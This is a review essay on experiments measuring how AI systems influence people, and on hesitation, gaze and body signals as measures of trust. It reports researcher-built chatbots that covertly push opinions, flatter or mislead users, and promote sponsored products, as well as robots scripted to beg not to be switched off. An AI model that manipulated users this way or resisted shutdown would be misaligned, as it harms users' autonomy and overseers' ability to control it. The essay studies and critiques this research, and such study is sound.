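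Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these problems in two experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group had an AI assistant that favoured testing, another wrote unaided, and a third read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing. The assistant shifted opinions more than the list did, so new information alone does not explain its influence. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking. The researchers had recorded these people's opinions weeks earlier, so they did not have to rely on participants' memory of what they used to think.

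People who used a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Yet about three-quarters of them called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions. This suggests that reading suggestions can be enough to change opinions, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose whether to accept suggestions. Those who accepted none may have differed from the control group from the start.

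### Whether warnings help

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in opinion, so it seems unlikely that the assistant influenced people only because they didn't know it was biased.

Other experiments give mixed results. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people in the United States talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying the model was biased against their political party reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who read it argued back more. A warning about political opponents may alarm people more than a warning about a writing tool.

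However, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found no benefit from disclosure. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as persuasive when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. People can know that an AI is biased and still follow it, so researchers who want to measure unnoticed influence have to ask participants about the influence as well as the bias.

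### Fifty experts and a coin flip

Specialists can also be easy to influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analysed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent argued for.

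A coin flip set the agent's preference, so someone who ignored the agent would match it half the time, but these experts matched it 86% of the time. They chose a given option in 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and in about 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Unless some experts deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, its preference determined about 72% of the decisions. A decision that matched the agent's preference therefore had about a five in six chance (72 of every 86) of having been caused by it. If the effect is large enough, researchers can learn a good deal about individual decisions from a group comparison.

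The agent's influence on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant.

When the researchers asked the experts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half also rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These answers don't show that the experts were unaware of the agent's influence. A statistician who is asked to justify a method will normally explain its merits without saying who suggested it.

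### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hidden influence is not always large. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

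The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like that of the writing assistants in 2023, is well outside this range.

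The two findings are compatible because the experiments delivered the arguments very differently. The writing assistants made suggestions while people were composing a post on the survey's topic, and people took the survey soon afterwards. The covert chatbot made its arguments only when its topic came up, so someone who mostly asked it for recipes may hardly have seen one. The chatbot experiment therefore measured the effect of having such a chatbot for eight weeks rather than the effect of each argument, and the former is more relevant to everyday use. Velez and colleagues also point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the political risk.

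Implicit measures could also have overstated the influence of the covert arguments. If the arguments had made people hesitate, a researcher might have inferred a substantial hidden influence from the hesitation, even though people's opinions had barely changed.

### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

Asking people only at the end whether they were aware of an AI's influence misses what they noticed along the way. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) also recorded awareness during the conversation. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points, for example by flattering them before making a suggestion or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. People could flag any message that seemed manipulative. The researchers recorded whether people went along with each attempt,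 and asked them at the end how present such tactics had been.

There were five groups of 30. One had no help, and two learned about the tactics in advance. The other two had AI Watchdog, an animated dog that barked when a separate AI model detected a suspicious message and asked the user to reconsider. One of these two groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply. Only the warnings that people could dismiss significantly reduced compliance:

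| Measure | No help | Dismissable warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages flagged | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Steered choices in which people went along | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| Reported presence of manipulation (1–7) | 3.51 | 3.12 |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. The table shows that researchers can't use one as a substitute for the other. But it is poor evidence that people resisted without awareness, because the people who got warnings had just read that a message might be manipulative. They also had little reason to flag a message that the dog had already pointed out. With only 30 people per group, the researchers themselves rule out only large effects on flagging and reported awareness.

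The 71.7% doesn't measure the chatbot's influence either, because the chatbot tried to steer all five groups, and people might have accepted many of the same suggestions from a neutral one. For example, they accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, but nobody received those suggestions without it. The experiment does measure the influence of the warnings, which reduced compliance by 18 percentage points.

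### Three self-reports that are easy to confuse

"Self-reports did not change" can refer to at least three different questions:

| Self-report | Example | What a difference between randomised groups shows |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | "Is social media good for society?" | The AI influenced the opinion people report |
| Trust in the AI | "Do you trust this assistant?" | The AI condition changed people's attitude to the system |
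| Belief about influence | "Did the assistant change your thinking?" | The AI condition changed what people believe about its effect on them |

In the writing-assistant experiments, people's reported opinions shifted, although most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Questionnaires were therefore enough to detect the unnoticed influence, without an implicit measure.

Trust is a poor indicator of whether an opinion has changed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI changed beliefs in both directions, but people reported more trust in AI when it had argued for the conspiracy. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students often adopted the answer of an assistant they said they would be unlikely to follow.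 In the AI Watchdog experiment, trust was only weakly correlated with compliance (r = .22), and average trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

People who are influenced equally can also differ in whether they believe they were influenced. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of houses. The prices swayed estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it while the agents largely denied it. A researcher who relied on the agents' denials would have wrongly concluded that expertise had protected them.

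People's answers to even a good question about their opinions can fail to reveal a change in their behaviour. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The AI generally advised them to spend less, and its advice changed how their expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Yet their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation stayed largely the same.

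For this reason, some researchers compare actions directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They report that persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, compared with ordinary search.

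In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This figure compares AI with human persuaders, so it does not show how much people would have given if nobody had asked.

### What an implicit signal could add

A randomised comparison can establish influence that nobody noticed, but a final judgment doesn't show when a person's opinion changed. Jakesch and colleagues could partly tell this from the posts people wrote, which leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. Someone who only reads an AI's advice leaves no such record, but implicit signals such as eye movements or pauses might show which part of the advice affected them.

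Williams-Ceci suggests three possible reasons why writing with a biased assistant changes opinions. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily. The final opinion is the same in each case, so a signal might also help explain how the influence works.

Writing time, for example, can be hard to interpret. In the 2023 experiment, the assistants affected the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds almost twice as much as those of people who took four to six minutes. The quick writers may have thought less about the suggestions, or they may have been quick because accepting ready-made sentences saved them time.

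Detecting AI influence in one person would be the most ambitious use of final judgments, and researchers can already estimate it if the person makes many decisions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), each participant judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Participants changed their answer in about 33% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% when it matched.

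A loan officer could similarly judge 300 applications, with advice from the system on a random half. The difference between the officer's refusal rates with and without advice would have a 95% margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. With 40 applications, the margin would be about ±31 points. The result would be an average over the officer's decisions, and it would understate the influence if advice on some applications changed how the officer judged those without advice. This carryover is a realistic concern because Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with a biased AI became more biased.

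An implicit signal would be most valuable when a person makes only one decision or a few. But researchers can't check the signal case by case, because they never observe what the same person would have decided without the system. They would have to demonstrate in a randomised experiment that the system has more influence on people who show the signal than on people who don't. This is difficult if the signal is a pause over the advice, because a control group that gets no advice has no comparable pause to measure.

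## Hesitation and decision time

Hesitation latency is the time between the moment a person could act on advice and the moment they do. For a loan officer considering an AI's recommendation, it can include reading the recommendation, weighing it against the application, settling on an answer and pressing a key. To find out whether two extra seconds came from doubt, a researcher has to separate these steps, and psychologists have a standard mathematical model for this.

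### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options, such as accepting or rejecting a recommendation. A person considering the choice picks up evidence bit by bit, some of it for one option and some for the other. In the model, the running total of this evidence moves up and down at random but drifts in one direction on average. When it reaches an upper boundary, the person accepts, and when it reaches a lower boundary, they reject. Four quantities determine what people choose and how long they take:

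- **Drift rate (v):** how fast the total moves on average, and in which direction. Clear evidence produces a high drift rate.
- **Boundary separation (a):** the distance between the boundaries, or how much evidence a person needs before deciding. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, a test of what researchers can learn from such models, describes it as a measure of caution.
- **Starting point (z):** where the total begins. A person who leans towards accepting before seeing any evidence starts closer to the upper boundary.
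- **Non-decision time (t):** the time for everything else, such as seeing the screen and moving a hand.

If the total starts midway between the boundaries and the random movement has a standard size, two formulas follow:

- Share of choices that match the evidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))
- Mean response time = t + (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−av)) / (1 + e^(−av))

Suppose that the system gives the officer sound recommendations, so the evidence favours accepting them. The first row of the table shows a typical officer, and each of the others changes one quantity:

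| What changes | v | a | t | Mean response time | Sound recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 s | 3.3 s | 92% |
| Weaker evidence | 0.21 | 4 | 0.5 s | 4.3 s | 70% |
| More caution | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 s | 4.3 s | 95% |
| More text to read | 0.6 | 4 | 1.5 s | 4.3 s | 92% |

Weaker evidence, greater caution and extra reading time can each lengthen the average pause by one second. The error rate helps tell them apart, because weaker evidence leads to more mistakes and greater caution leads to fewer. The spread of response times also helps, because extra reading time delays every response equally, while the other two changes mostly lengthen the slow ones.

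Researchers who look at speed or accuracy alone can draw the wrong conclusion. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* gives the example of two people who take a word-recognition test. One is slower but makes fewer mistakes, so this person seems better at the task when judged by accuracy and worse when judged by speed. An evidence accumulation model can show that both are equally able and that the slower person is more cautious.

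Fast decisions are just as ambiguous, because acceptance times alone cannot distinguish an officer who is biased toward accepting from one who reads applications unusually well. An officer whose starting point is three-quarters of the way to "accept" accepts sound recommendations in an average of 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for the typical officer. The biased officer also accepts 30% of recommendations that are unsound to the same degree, compared with 8% for the typical officer. An unbiased officer who reads applications unusually well (v = 1.32) accepts sound recommendations as quickly as the biased officer, but accepts fewer than 1% of unsound ones.

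### Where trust enters the model

Researchers disagree about which of the four quantities trust should change. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people who are used to fluent AI output start very close to "accept". It treats very short decision times as a sign that people have skipped checking. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023) considers it plausible that expectations change the boundaries. On this view, people who expect an AI to help them need less evidence, so they decide faster and less accurately.

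*A race to belief* attributes trust mainly to the drift rate. In this 2025 study, 102 Colombian students read 30 hypothetical situations and indicated on a slider whether they would rather consult an AI or a person. Some situations called for facts and others for advice on personal matters. The researchers fitted the model to the students' choices and response times, with the AI at the lower boundary and the person at the upper one:

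| Estimate | Factual situations | Social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate (negative = towards the AI) | −1.26 | 0.70 |
| Boundary separation | 2.94 | 3.37 |
| Starting point (0 = AI, 1 = person) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The students favoured the AI for facts more strongly than they favoured people for social advice. The study concludes that the drift rate, not initial bias, explains the difference between the two kinds of situation. But its equations include only one starting point for all situations, so the analysis could not have found a difference in initial bias.

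The equations also include only one non-decision time, estimated at about 2.4 seconds, so any extra time spent reading the social situations would appear as a slower drift or wider boundaries. The AI always appeared on the left, so the starting point could also reflect a habit of favouring one side, but such a habit can't explain why preferences reversed between factual and social situations.

The study also reports an average correlation of .74 between the drift rate and the slider's position as evidence that the drift rate measures trust from moment to moment. This evidence is largely circular, because the students used the slider to make the choices that went into the model. The researchers also used the same drift rate for every student in a given situation, so the correlation mainly shows that students agreed about which situations suited an AI.

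The students' quick preference for AI on factual questions could mean that they were not vigilant, as the study suggests. They may also have had good reasons to think a chatbot would know the answer. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody received advice that could turn out to be right or wrong.

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* used a related model to study how people weigh advice once they have it. In this model, evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing accumulate separately. In both experiments, evidence accumulated equally fast whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Evidence for agreeing accumulated faster than evidence for disagreeing when the advice was what the study calls congruent, and more slowly when it wasn't. People could therefore prefer to ask an AI about some topics and still process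 its advice in much the same way as a human's.

### The sign problem

Researchers who use delays to measure trust also have to decide whether a longer delay means more trust or less. Kohn and colleagues list conventions that treat both fast decisions about advice and slow responses to events such as alarms as signs of trust. A slow decision suggests less trust because the person seems to want to consider other options. A slow response suggests that the operator was relying on the system and was not ready to take over, although Kohn and colleagues add that the evidence on slow responses is mixed.

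Both interpretations can be right because the delays arise differently. An officer considering a recommendation is choosing between two answers, while an operator who hears an alarm may have only one sensible response. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which applies these models to traffic, describes a version for single-response cases. It has one boundary, which represents an action such as braking, and it predicts when people will act but not which action they will choose. An operator who was looking elsewhere starts gathering evidence late, so the delay partly reflects where their attention was before the alarm.

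In practice it is often unclear which interpretation applies. In a later passage, Kohn and colleagues describe decision time as the time between an alert and the operator's response, and interpret a fast response as trust. An operator who takes three seconds to respond to an alarm would then trust the system less than one who takes one second, which is the opposite of what the earlier passage implies.

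The meaning of a response time depends on what the operator is trusting. A quick response to an alarm suggests that the operator believes the alarm, while a slow response to a silent failure, which the operator has to notice unprompted, suggests that they trusted the system to work. Someone who trusts both the alarm and the system may be slow to look up and then quick to act, and the total time will hide both effects.

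A similar problem affects decision time even when people only have to accept or reject advice. In the drift-diffusion model, decision speed depends on how strong the evidence is, whichever option it favours. With the figures in the first table, an officer who leans clearly towards accepting, or equally clearly towards rejecting, takes 3.3 seconds on average, while an officer with no leaning takes 4.5 seconds. Firm trust and firm distrust can therefore produce equally short decision times. Researchers can partly solve this by analysing accepted and rejected recommendations separately.

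### Decision time and mouse movements

A direct way to test decision time is to compare it with people's ratings of trust. Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, with 146 people and 5,840 trials. In each trial, participants read a tweet, clicked a button to see an AI's opinion on whether it was offensive, and then clicked their own answer. Immediately afterwards, they rated their trust in the AI's recommendation and their confidence in their own decision. Each participant worked with one AI that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 60% of the time.

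Dechant and colleagues expected people who trusted the AI to answer sooner, start moving the mouse earlier and take a straighter path to the button. They tested nine features of the movement, four of which appear in the table. The betas show how many standard deviations a measure changes when a rating rises by one standard deviation:

| Measure | Beta for trust in the AI | Beta for own confidence | Variance explained by the full model |
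|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the trial | −.07 | −.13 | 3% |
| Time to the first mouse movement | −.02 (not significant) | −.12 | 1.6% |
| Average speed of the mouse | .12 | .17 | 8% |
| Distance the mouse travelled | −.05 | −.05 | 0.9% |

People who trusted the AI more answered slightly faster, but trial time is a very weak indicator of trust. The 3% also includes the contributions of age, gender, the AI's accuracy and people's confidence in themselves. Age alone predicted trial time about as well as trust did (beta = .07). Trust did not predict how long people waited before first moving the mouse, arguably the study's purest measure of hesitation, or how far they strayed from a straight path.

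Confidence in one's own decision predicted trial time almost twice as strongly as trust in the AI did. Someone who is sure that a tweet is offensive will answer quickly whatever they think of the AI. A researcher who recorded only the time could easily mistake this confidence for trust.

The results also illustrate the sign problem. Although higher trust was associated with faster answers overall, people with low trust tended to answer very quickly with the less accurate AI. They may have stopped considering its advice. Dechant and colleagues did not analyse accepted and rejected advice separately, so their results can't confirm this.

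Two features of the study make even the small effects uncertain. The analysis treated the 5,840 trials as independent, although each person contributed 40. This usually makes results look more statistically significant than they are, and it mixes differences between people with changes within one person. People also gave their ratings after answering, so noticing that a decision had been slow might have led them to rate their confidence lower. On the other hand, people risked little by misjudging a tweet, and trust might affect behaviour more when the stakes are higher.

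The experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with three groups who also read an explanation by a large language model (LLM). People who read the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond than the others, but this result was exploratory (p = .03), and response times in the persuasion groups varied widely.

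The explanations appeared word by word, and the researchers started the clock only when the text was complete. This kept display time out of the measure, but it also let the groups that saw explanations start thinking before the timing began. The group with no explanation had no such chance, so the measured difference may be too small. The delay also doesn't show whether people were resisting the argument, rereading it or gradually accepting it.

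### Switching off a robot

In some of the best-known experiments on hesitation, people have to switch off a robot. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with a small talking robot for eight minutes. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions and was either agreeable or pushy. Participants had learned beforehand that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged them not to.

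Everyone switched it off, but some groups took much longer than others:

| Suggestions | Agreeable robot | Pushy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 34.5 s (8 people) | 15.3 s (8 people) |
| Poor | 17.7 s (11 people) | 11.8 s (11 people) |

Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people hesitated three times as long before switching off the intelligent, agreeable robot because it seemed more alive. But hesitation was their only measure of how alive the robot seemed, so nothing else in the experiment supports that interpretation. People enjoyed the game more with the robot that gave poor suggestions, so enjoyment doesn't explain the delay. The measured time also included the robot's begging, so part of the delay may have been politeness.

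The size of the effect is very uncertain. Bartneck and colleagues excluded 11 of the 49 participants, seven because of a software error and four because of procedural irregularities, and they urge great care with the results. The longest and shortest averages differ by 22.7 seconds, but the published figures give a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 42 seconds.

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 85 people. Participants planned a week and answered questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao chatted about itself and made jokes with half of them, and kept strictly to the task with the rest. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. In half of each group, Nao objected and said it was scared. The researchers measured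 how long people took to first try to switch the robot off, starting after any objection so its length did not count.

People waited 10.0 seconds on average if the robot had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted that a social conversation would make people wait longer, but it shortened the wait:

| Conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
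| Social | 6.2 s (SD 4.6) | 5.1 s (SD 2.2) |
| Strictly functional | 14.4 s (SD 15.4) | 4.3 s (SD 2.5) |

The effect of the objection thus comes mostly from one group, in which the times varied enormously. The published averages imply that this group had only 14 people. Its standard deviation was larger than its average, and since nobody can wait less than zero seconds, a few people must have waited very long. For example, three people who waited 43 seconds and eleven who waited 6.6 seconds would produce almost exactly these figures. In that case, most of the group would have hesitated only slightly longer than people who had the social conversation. Horstmann and colleagues report neither medians nor any check for outliers, but they published their data, so other researchers can check for outliers themselves.

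The study's statistical test also assumes that times vary about equally in every group. Welch's t-test, which does not require equal variation, still shows on the published figures that the objection lengthened the wait (p ≈ .02), by somewhere between 1 and 10 seconds. But among people who heard the objection, the difference in waiting time between the functional and social conversations is no longer significant (p ≈ .075, compared with the reported .004). The objection very probably made people hesitate, but the surprising effect of the conversation needs replication.

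Horstmann and colleagues excluded the 14 people who left the robot on from the analysis of waiting times, because these people had no time to record. Thirteen of them had heard the objection. The average of 10.0 seconds for the people who heard it therefore leaves out the 30% whom the robot affected most, and probably understates the effect. Survival analysis could have included these people by counting them as still waiting when the experimenter came back. The researchers also excluded two other people, one who misunderstood the announcement and one who forgot how to switch the robot off.

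### Trust, surprise, sympathy or confusion

Trust is an unlikely explanation for these delays. Once the tasks were over, the participants did not depend on the robot for anything and had little to lose by switching it off. At most, they may have believed the robot when it said it was scared.

Horstmann and colleagues asked everyone for their reasons. They published those of the 14 people who left the robot on, but not those of the people who hesitated and then switched it off. Of the 14, eight felt sorry for the robot and six did not want to act against its will, while only one mentioned surprise. These answers make sympathy seem more plausible than surprise as an explanation for hesitation, but the analysis of waiting times left these 14 people out.

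Sympathy explains the results less well among people who switched the robot off. They should have felt more sympathy after a social conversation, and so waited longer, but they waited less. People who had the social conversation liked the robot more and in turn felt more stress afterwards, but liking did not explain how long they waited.

Horstmann and colleagues favour the explanation that people were surprised and confused when a robot that had kept strictly to its task suddenly said it was afraid, and needed time to make sense of this. The explanation fits the long wait in that group, but the researchers proposed it only after seeing the result. They also suggest curiosity as a cause, because the objection delayed people with a strong interest in technology but had no significant effect on those with little interest.

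Some people may also have been unsure what the experimenter wanted. When Horstmann and colleagues asked whether the announcement had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5), answers averaged 2.9 and varied widely. Everyone heard the same announcement, so its wording alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But a robot's objection gives people a reason to consider whether they have to obey.

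Another experiment could separate some of these explanations. The robot could plead to stay on in one group and say something equally unexpected but unemotional in another, such as a sentence about the weather. If both groups hesitated equally, surprise would be enough to explain the delay. Researchers could also ask participants about surprise and sympathy and compare the groups' answers. Horstmann and colleagues did ask how certain people were and whether they had scruples, but they published only averages across all participants. Their results therefore can't show that hesitation revealed something that self-reports missed.

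### A robot's gaze

In one experiment, a robot delayed people's decisions just by looking at them. *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity and delays decision-making processes* (Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment, in which people played Chicken against iCub, a humanoid robot. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to yield or keep going. *Mutual gaze with a robot influences social decision-making* (Kompatsiari, Belkaid and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Before each move, the 40 participants had to look at the robot, which either looked back or avoided eye contact. It looked back in 70% of rounds for one group and 30% for the other. The robot's gaze did not predict its next move.

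Players took longer to decide when the robot looked at them. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model and found that the delay came from a wider boundary separation, which is usually interpreted as players becoming more cautious and wanting more evidence before they chose.

The model doesn't explain why the players would want more evidence. *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions*, an announcement by the Italian Institute of Technology, suggests two possible reasons. The players may have thought harder about what the robot would do, or had to make an effort to ignore its gaze. Kompatsiari and colleagues lean towards the second, partly because of the players' brain activity. In Chicken, researchers can't check whether slower players make fewer mistakes, as they can in the word-recognition example, because the best move depends on what the opponent does.

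Neither explanation requires a change in trust. The robot was an opponent and gave no advice, so a longer pause doesn't mean people were less willing to depend on it. The delay also isn't evidence of an influence that people failed to report, since neither Kompatsiari and colleagues nor IIT mentions a questionnaire. A robot's stare is easy to notice, so many players might have been able to say that it distracted them.

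## Gaze and brain signals of attention

Most gaze and brain measures of trust in AI rest on the idea that people give less attention to checking a system they trust. A loan officer who trusts an AI system's estimate of an applicant's income has little reason to compare it with the applicant's bank statements. If this is right, researchers could track trust from minute to minute, without interrupting people, by recording where their attention goes.

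### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker is a camera that estimates where a person is looking, often more than a hundred times a second. The eyes rest on one spot for a moment (a fixation) and then jump to the next (a saccade). Researchers choose the threshold for counting a fixation. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026), for example, counted one when the gaze stayed within a small area for at least 80 milliseconds. Researchers then mark areas of interest on the scene, such as the road or the dashboard, and assign each fixation to one of them.

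Monitoring frequency is how often a person looks at the system, or at what it controls, in a given period. Some studies instead report the share of time spent looking, as *How Can I Trust You?* does for drivers who divide their attention between the road and another task. In one minute, a driver could glance at the road ten times for a second each or look once for ten seconds. The share of time is the same, but the driver who glances often is more likely to catch a sudden problem.

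Fewer glances can indicate trust only under certain conditions. The system's work has to appear in a separate place, so that researchers can tell when people are checking it. People also need something else to look at, because someone with nothing else to do may watch the system whether they trust it or not. Checking also has to set them back in some way, such as by slowing their progress on the other task. Kohn and colleagues add that glances are relevant only when trust in the system matters.

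Automated driving can meet these conditions well, since a driver can't watch the road and read a tablet at once. Office software often doesn't meet them, because if the loan officer's screen shows the recommendation beside the application, a long look at the recommendation is as ambiguous as a long pause. With a chatbot, people mostly look at the answer they asked for. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, a study of medical chatbots, uses gaze more cautiously, to learn how people process a chatbot's human-like features, and measures trust separately.

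### Evidence from drivers and pedestrians

Hergeth and colleagues reported the best-known evidence in 2016. Their 35 participants worked on a visually demanding task unrelated to driving while a simulated car drove itself. Those who reported more trust monitored the automation less often, and monitoring became less frequent as trust rose over the session. The study measured self-reported trust with a single question, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*, an overview of trust and its measurement.

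The change over the session is weaker evidence than the difference between people, because boredom or growing interest in the other task could also have reduced monitoring while trust happened to rise. The sample of 35 also leaves the strength of any correlation uncertain. A correlation of −.40, for instance, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.65 to −.08.

Later studies found the same pattern. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust scanned the road more often, and drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos. The low-trust drivers also had larger pupils at first, although studies have reported conflicting results on pupil size and trust.

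Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, as well as gaze. Drivers who reported more trust watched the road less, attended more to another task and had lower skin conductance. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted trust ratings better than either did alone. This improvement is plausible because gaze shows what drivers attend to and skin conductance shows how tense or alert they are. But a second predictor almost always improves the fit within one sample, so the improvement needs testing on new drivers.

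*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* gives a more detailed picture of how strong the relation is. It reports how people's trust correlated with the time they spent looking at approaching automated cars, which drove defensively, normally or aggressively:

| What the pedestrian was doing | Defensive cars | Normal cars | Aggressive cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to cross | −.07 | −.24 | −.13 |
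| Crossing | −.23 | −.34 | −.25 |
| Doing a task beside the crosswalk | −.03 | −.03 | .00 |

Only the correlations of −.34 and −.25 are statistically significant. The relation is strongest while people are crossing, when a car could hit them, and disappears once they are busy at the side. This supports Kohn and colleagues' point that gaze is relevant only when trust matters. Even during crossing, gaze at the cars accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust. Looking at the crosswalk and the buildings beyond it correlated more strongly with trust, at up to .44, presumably because people who felt safe looked where they were going.

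### Studies in which gaze and ratings disagree

Strauch, Mühl and colleagues (2019), in *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*, studied passengers, first in real traffic and then in a simulator. They counted how often passengers looked at areas relevant to safety, such as the road and the steering wheel, and asked for trust ratings. The two measures responded to different things:

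| Comparison | Gaze | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Real car: automation or human driver | More looks at safety-relevant areas with automation | Little difference |
| Simulator: automation or supposed human driver | No clear difference | Lower trust in automation |
| Simulator: different driving styles | No difference | Trust changed with style |

Passengers in the simulator reported distrust that their gaze did not reveal, whereas a researcher who had only the real-car results might infer that passengers distrusted the automation without knowing or admitting it. Strauch and colleagues also found smaller correlations between gaze and trust than earlier studies of drivers had, and suggest that gaze may be a less complete substitute for ratings in passengers than in drivers. Passengers can't brake or steer, so they gain less from watching the road.

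The difference between simulator and road probably has several causes. On a real road the passenger can get hurt, so watching traffic makes sense even for people who trust the car. Some of the extra looks may also have been curiosity, since a steering wheel that turns by itself is an unusual sight and Strauch and colleagues counted looks at the wheel as relevant to safety. In a simulator nobody can get hurt, so people may not bother to look, but they can still say how much they would trust such a car.

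Differences in risk can also produce a correlation between gaze and trust. The 40 drivers in *How Can I Trust You?* rated their trust at 5.72 on average during a low-risk drive and 3.77 during a high-risk one. Dangerous situations also give drivers more reason to watch the road. A researcher who pooled both drives could therefore find that low trust went with more monitoring, even if drivers with different levels of trust monitored equally within each drive.

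Signals from the body are also harder to interpret on the road. In Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, 30 people drove a Toyota with driving support on Dutch roads and rated their trust aloud every 40 seconds. Skin conductance responded most clearly to risky events, but it stood out from its normal level in fewer than half of them. Heart rate and pupil size rose only with strong braking or when the car steered to keep its lane. Stapel and colleagues conclude that these signals respond to perceived risk but are not specific enough to detect single events. The study also had no eye-tracking data for ten drivers because they needed their own glasses.

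In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report what looks like distrust that participants' ratings did not show. Thirteen people sat in a simulated automated car that drove the same route smoothly, aggressively and hesitantly. Aggressive driving significantly lowered trust ratings, but hesitant driving, in which the car crept along and stopped for too long, did not (p = .77). However, there were 201 fixations longer than 400 milliseconds in the hesitant drive, compared with 115 in the smooth one. Li and colleagues suggest that this increase may reflect reduced trust.

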